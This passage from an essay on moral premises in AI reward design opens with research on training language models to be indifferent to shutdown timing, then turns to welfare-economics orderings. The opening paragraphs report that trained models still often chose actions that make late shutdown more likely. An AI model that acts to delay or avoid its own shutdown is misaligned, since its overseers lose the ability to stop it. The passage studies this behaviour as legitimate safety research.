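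*Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, updated in October 2026, extends the method to neural networks and to four language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. In one training question, the model can produce work that scores 5 and then shut down, or run twice as long and produce work that scores 9. Training aims for the model to choose each option about half the time. A model that does this treats the options as incomparable rather than being indifferent between them, because the 4-point gap doesn't settle its choice.

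On new tasks, the language models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for how evenly they chose, on a measure where a fair coin would average about 0.90. Models trained with an ordinary reward scored at most 0.06. The models also almost always picked the better of two runs of the same length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that the researchers measure performance relative to run length, so a short run can get the top score while achieving less than a long one. Dividing by the best score for each length is another case of rescaling.

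A harder test resembles Pareto dominance, with scores compared separately at each of the two possible run lengths. In one example, the model could make a late shutdown more likely, but its score would fall from 3 to 1 if it shut down early and from 9 to 7 if it shut down late. This option is worse at both lengths but raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5. Models trained with the ordinary reward chose the dominated option in 86% to 98% of their answers. After the new training, all four models still chose it most of the time, in 66% to 93% of answers. They followed dominance more reliably when it agreed with the expected score. When changing the shutdown time improved the score at one length and lowered it at neither, they took the action in at least 95% of answers.

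The method would be harder to apply to the welfare of groups. A developer can easily observe the length of a run and immediately tell from it which pairs should stay unranked. With return vectors, the developer would have to estimate every group's returns and work out which policies are undominated before rewarding an even choice among them.

Some weighting remains even in the shutdown case. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, an agent with no preference between run lengths will maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. If an action improves the result of a short run but worsens that of a long one, the agent still has to trade one against the other, and the rate at which it does so is in effect a weighting.

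## Which moral commitments stay in the ordering itself?

Leaving some pairs unranked spares the designer from choosing exact weights, but the remaining rankings still rest on moral premises. Anyone who rejects those premises will regard the training target as biased, even if it contains no weights.

### Whose welfare counts, and how to measure it

Pareto dominance requires the least agreement. It never compares one group's welfare with another's, so people only have to agree on who belongs in the return vector and what counts as a gain for them. Even those choices can be contentious. In their transport tests, Michailidis and colleagues group neighbourhoods by house price, so many households share one entry. Suppose an entry adds up the welfare of two households, and a policy change raises one household's welfare by 4 points and lowers the other's by 3. The entry rises by 1, so the change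 is a Pareto improvement if no other group loses. If each household had its own entry, the ordering would not rank the change.

Generalized Lorenz dominance also assumes that welfare is comparable across individuals, that it doesn't matter who gets which return (anonymity), and that transfers from the better-off to the worse-off are improvements.

Economists face the problem of comparability when they compare households of different sizes. A couple needs more income than a single person to live equally well, but experts disagree about how much more. Fleurbaey, Hagneré and Trannoy (2001), in *Welfare Comparisons With Bounded Equivalence Scales*, cite a list of 34 conversion scales and attribute the variety to a conceptual rather than a statistical difficulty. They therefore use a range of scales. Suppose the experts agree only that a couple needs between 1.3 and 1.7 times as much. They would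 then all consider a couple with less than $13,000 worse off than a single person with $10,000. A small transfer from the single person to a couple with $12,000 is therefore an improvement, but a transfer to a couple with $15,000 remains unranked. A designer could likewise use a range for each group's welfare scale, but the ordering would then rank fewer policies.

In *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021) call anonymity a "fundamental equal-treatment property". It makes policy B's returns of (12, 7, 3) exactly as good as (3, 7, 12). People who think group 3 has a stronger claim, perhaps because of past neglect, cannot accept this equivalence.

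### Which moral theories accept which rankings

Suppose one person has 7 and another has 1, and a policy moves 3 from the first to the second. Generalized Lorenz dominance ranks the result, (4, 4), above the original because its running totals are (4, 8) instead of (1, 8). The table shows what several moral views imply about this transfer and the two orderings.

| View | Pareto dominance | Generalized Lorenz dominance | Moving from (7, 1) to (4, 4) |
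|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | Accepts | Accepts, or sees a tie | Equally good |
| Prioritarian | Accepts | Accepts | Better |
| Leximin | Accepts | Accepts | Better |
| Sufficientarian who counts people with at least 5 | Accepts, or sees a tie | Sometimes reverses it | Worse |
| Sufficientarian who also weighs shortfalls below 5 | Accepts | Depends on the penalty for falling short | Depends on the penalty |
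| Desert or entitlement | May reject undeserved gains | Rejects | Worse, if the first person earned the 7 |

A total utilitarian never reverses a generalized Lorenz ranking, because the dominating policy's total is at least as high. But in the five-policy example, the ordering puts E above C, while a utilitarian would call them tied because both total 20. Prioritarians give more weight to a gain the worse off its recipient is, so they approve of every narrowing transfer. Leximin compares the worst-off first and moves to the next position only to break a tie. It agrees with every generalized Lorenz ranking, because two policies' running totals first differ at the same position as their sorted returns, and the same policy is higher in both.

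Sufficientarians care most about whether people have enough. Harry Frankfurt proposed maximising the number of people who do. With a threshold of 5, the transfer reduces that number from one to zero. Bossert and colleagues note that Frankfurt's rule conflicts with both the Pareto and the Pigou-Dalton principles. It also ignores gains that lift nobody over the threshold.

Bossert and colleagues formalise a later version by Roger Crisp, which gives people below the threshold absolute priority and favours more equal returns among them, but is neutral about transfers between people who have enough. Some rules in the general class they define still reject the transfer in the example. Suppose a rule counts each person below 5 as a loss of K plus the square of their shortfall. The total loss is K + 16 before the transfer and 2K + 2 after it, so the rule rejects the transfer if K is more than 14.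 To exclude such rules, they add a principle in favour of transfers that narrow the gap between two people, even when the donor falls below the threshold. Sufficientarians who also accept this principle can accept every generalized Lorenz ranking, though they may treat some of the ranked pairs as ties.

Some objections of this kind are about measurement. If the numbers are phone calls and a patient needs five calls to benefit at all, (7, 1) may produce more health than (4, 4). Recording health instead of calls solves this, so no one has to adopt a threshold as a moral principle.

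Desert theorists object for a different reason. If both people earned what they have, the transfer takes 3 from someone who deserves to keep it. A designer could account for this by subtracting what each person deserves from that person's return. The vector is then (0, 0) before the transfer and (−3, 3) after it, and generalized Lorenz dominance ranks the first above the second. But someone has to decide what each person deserves, which is likely to be at least as controversial as choosing weights.

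Many ordinary people also reject the transfer principle. Magdalou and Moyes (2008), in *Social Welfare, Inequality and Deprivation*, cite several experiments in which many participants rejected it, and propose a weaker one. Under the weaker principle, a transfer to a poorer person is an improvement if the same amount comes from everyone at or above some position. Moving 1 unit from the third person to the second in (1, 3, 5, 7) gives (1, 4, 4, 7), which generalized Lorenz dominance ranks higher. The weaker principle doesn't rank it higher, because the richest person gives nothing. The resulting ordering never ranks more pairs than generalized Lorenz dominance, though it ranks the same three in the five-policy example. It is uncertain whether more people would accept the weaker principle, because the experiments did not establish why participants rejected the original.

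### Equal prospects or equal results

Suppose one policy tosses a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10), and another always returns (6, 4). The coin toss has expected returns of (5, 5), with running totals of (5, 10), so it dominates the certain policy, whose running totals are (4, 10). But however the coin lands, the result has running totals of (0, 10), which the certain policy dominates. The ranking therefore reverses depending on whether the designer averages before or after calculating the running totals. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), on where to place a shared facility, draws the same distinction between the worst expected cost and the expected worst cost.

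Michailidis and colleagues average first. In their tests, this makes no difference for a fixed transport line because the environment has no chance events. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, also average first when they steer a trained policy towards fairer returns. They argue that averaging the welfare scores of separate runs cannot ensure fairness. That may be right if fairness means equal prospects, but if it means equal results, the coin toss supports scoring each run before averaging.

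*Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) gives an example of how averaging each person's welfare across possible outcomes, before judging how it is distributed, can go wrong. In the example, climate change will either help high latitudes and hurt low ones, or do the reverse. Both outcomes leave welfare much more badly distributed than no change would. But if nobody's expected welfare falls, a planner who averages first concludes that the change is harmless, despite knowing that the result will be bad.

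Averaging afterwards has its own problems. It can ignore the value of a fair chance. If only one person can have a prize, tossing a coin for it scores the same as giving it to Ann. Fleurbaey replies that if a fair chance matters, the welfare numbers should include it. Averaging afterwards can also override what everyone wants. Suppose two people can either have 4 each for certain or take a gamble in which they both get 10 or both get 0, with equal probability. Each expects 5 from the gamble, and it creates no inequality. But a planner who averages square roots refuses the gamble, because it scores 1.58 per person and the certain option scores 2.

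Fleurbaey's solution is to replace each result with the welfare level that would be just as good if everyone had it, then average those levels. With square roots, the shared gamble scores 5 and beats the certain 4. The coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) scores only 2.5, so the rule still rejects it in favour of a certain 4 each, although both people expect 5 from the toss. Harsanyi's theorem implies that a planner who cares about inequality must either give up maximising expected social welfare or sometimes override people's expected interests.

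A stricter designer could demand fairness in every possible result, which randomising doesn't help achieve. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) studies goods that arrive one at a time, and notes that giving each to a random person makes everyone's expected share equal. But if a randomised method can guarantee something for every possible result, some method without randomness can guarantee it too.

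### When people consume several goods

Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003) show in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian* that transfer principles can conflict with Pareto dominance when there are several goods, people want them in different proportions, and the principle applies to the goods themselves. Under such a principle, a transfer is an improvement if the donor has more of every good than the recipient both before and after it.

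In the example below, two people receive hours of home care and taxi trips. For person 1, an hour of care is worth 2 points and a trip is worth 1. For person 2, an hour of care is worth 1 point and a trip is worth 2.

| Allocation | Person 1: hours, trips | Person 2: hours, trips | Welfare of person 1 | Welfare of person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 12, 1 | 15, 8 | 25 | 31 |
| X | 13, 4 | 14, 5 | 30 | 24 |
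| Y | 8, 15 | 1, 12 | 31 | 25 |
| Z | 5, 14 | 4, 13 | 24 | 30 |

A transfer of 1 hour and 3 trips from person 2 to person 1 turns W into X, so the transfer principle ranks X above W. Both people prefer Y to X. A transfer of 3 hours and 1 trip from person 1 to person 2 turns Y into Z, so the principle ranks Z above Y. But both people prefer W to Z, so the four rankings form a cycle, and a program that followed them all could loop forever.

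Using the transfer principle only in cases that Pareto dominance leaves unranked doesn't remove the conflict, because both transfers here are such cases. Fleurbaey and Trannoy prove that the conflict can arise whenever at least two people have different preferences. If the total of each good is fixed, it can arise only with three or more people.

The conflict can arise when the return vector records several goods for each person and the transfer principle is applied to them directly. It doesn't arise with a single good, or when the vector has one entry per person, measuring that person's welfare by their own preferences. In the latter case, the move from W to X changes (25, 31) to (30, 24), which generalized Lorenz dominance ranks lower. Scoring everyone's goods with one common formula also avoids the circle, but it can override people's own preferences.

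That may sometimes be acceptable. Fleurbaey and Trannoy defend comparing goods directly when reliable information about preferences is missing or would be wrong to use. Their example is the black market in kidneys, where poor people's willingness to sell is a doubtful guide to their welfare.

### When people join or leave

So far, every policy has affected the same people. Suppose two people have 6 each, and a third joins with 3 and harms nobody. Pareto dominance can't rank the two populations because it compares entries for the same people. Generalized Lorenz dominance, in its usual per-head form, ranks the larger population lower. A policy could then rank higher by driving the person with 3 out of the programme.

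Trannoy and Weymark propose using a *critical level*, the welfare at which adding a person makes the outcome neither better nor worse. In the example, we can give the smaller population an imaginary third member at that level. If the level is 2, we compare (6, 6, 2) with (6, 6, 3), so the larger population ranks higher. If it is 4, the smaller one does. If people agree only that the level lies between 2 and 4, the pair stays unranked, just as it might with a range of weights.

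Other commitments can narrow this range. Bossert and colleagues prove that anyone who accepts the Pareto principle, gives absolute priority to people below the sufficiency threshold, and uses the same critical level for every population must set that level at or above the threshold. If the threshold is 5, adding the person with 3 then makes things worse.

Duclos and Zabsonré (2010) warn in *Testing for Welfare Comparisons when Populations Differ in Size* that ignoring population size can seriously distort the evaluation of policies that affect population growth. Most training tasks don't involve births, and in those tasks the designer can avoid much of the problem by fixing the list of people at the start and continuing to measure the welfare of anyone who leaves.

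### What the premises offer in return

These premises are much less specific than a set of weights. A total utilitarian, a prioritarian and a supporter of leximin disagree about how much priority the worst-off deserve, but all three can accept a generalized Lorenz ranking without reversing any of their judgements. Equal weights would suit only the utilitarian. Trannoy (1999), in *Egalitarisme de la dominance et utilitarisme*, likewise argues that utilitarians and egalitarians can support Lorenz comparisons of income, although utilitarians must assume "common utility" to do so.

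The premises are also easier to discuss, because people can say whether it matters who gets which return more easily than whether a weight should be 0.42 or 0.44. This helps only if designers state the premises. Michailidis and colleagues say their method doesn't predefine a notion of fairness, yet it relies on the transfer principle. They also acknowledge that stricter dominance rules build in preferences "implicitly". A planner told only that the method uses no weights would not know what it assumes.

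If some of the people involved reject a premise, the designer can drop it and keep the rankings that don't depend on it. If someone who judges policies by how many people are above a threshold rejects the transfer principle, the designer can compare sorted returns position by position, which keeps two of the three rankings in the five-policy example. If someone else rejects anonymity, the designer is left with Pareto dominance, which gives one ranking.
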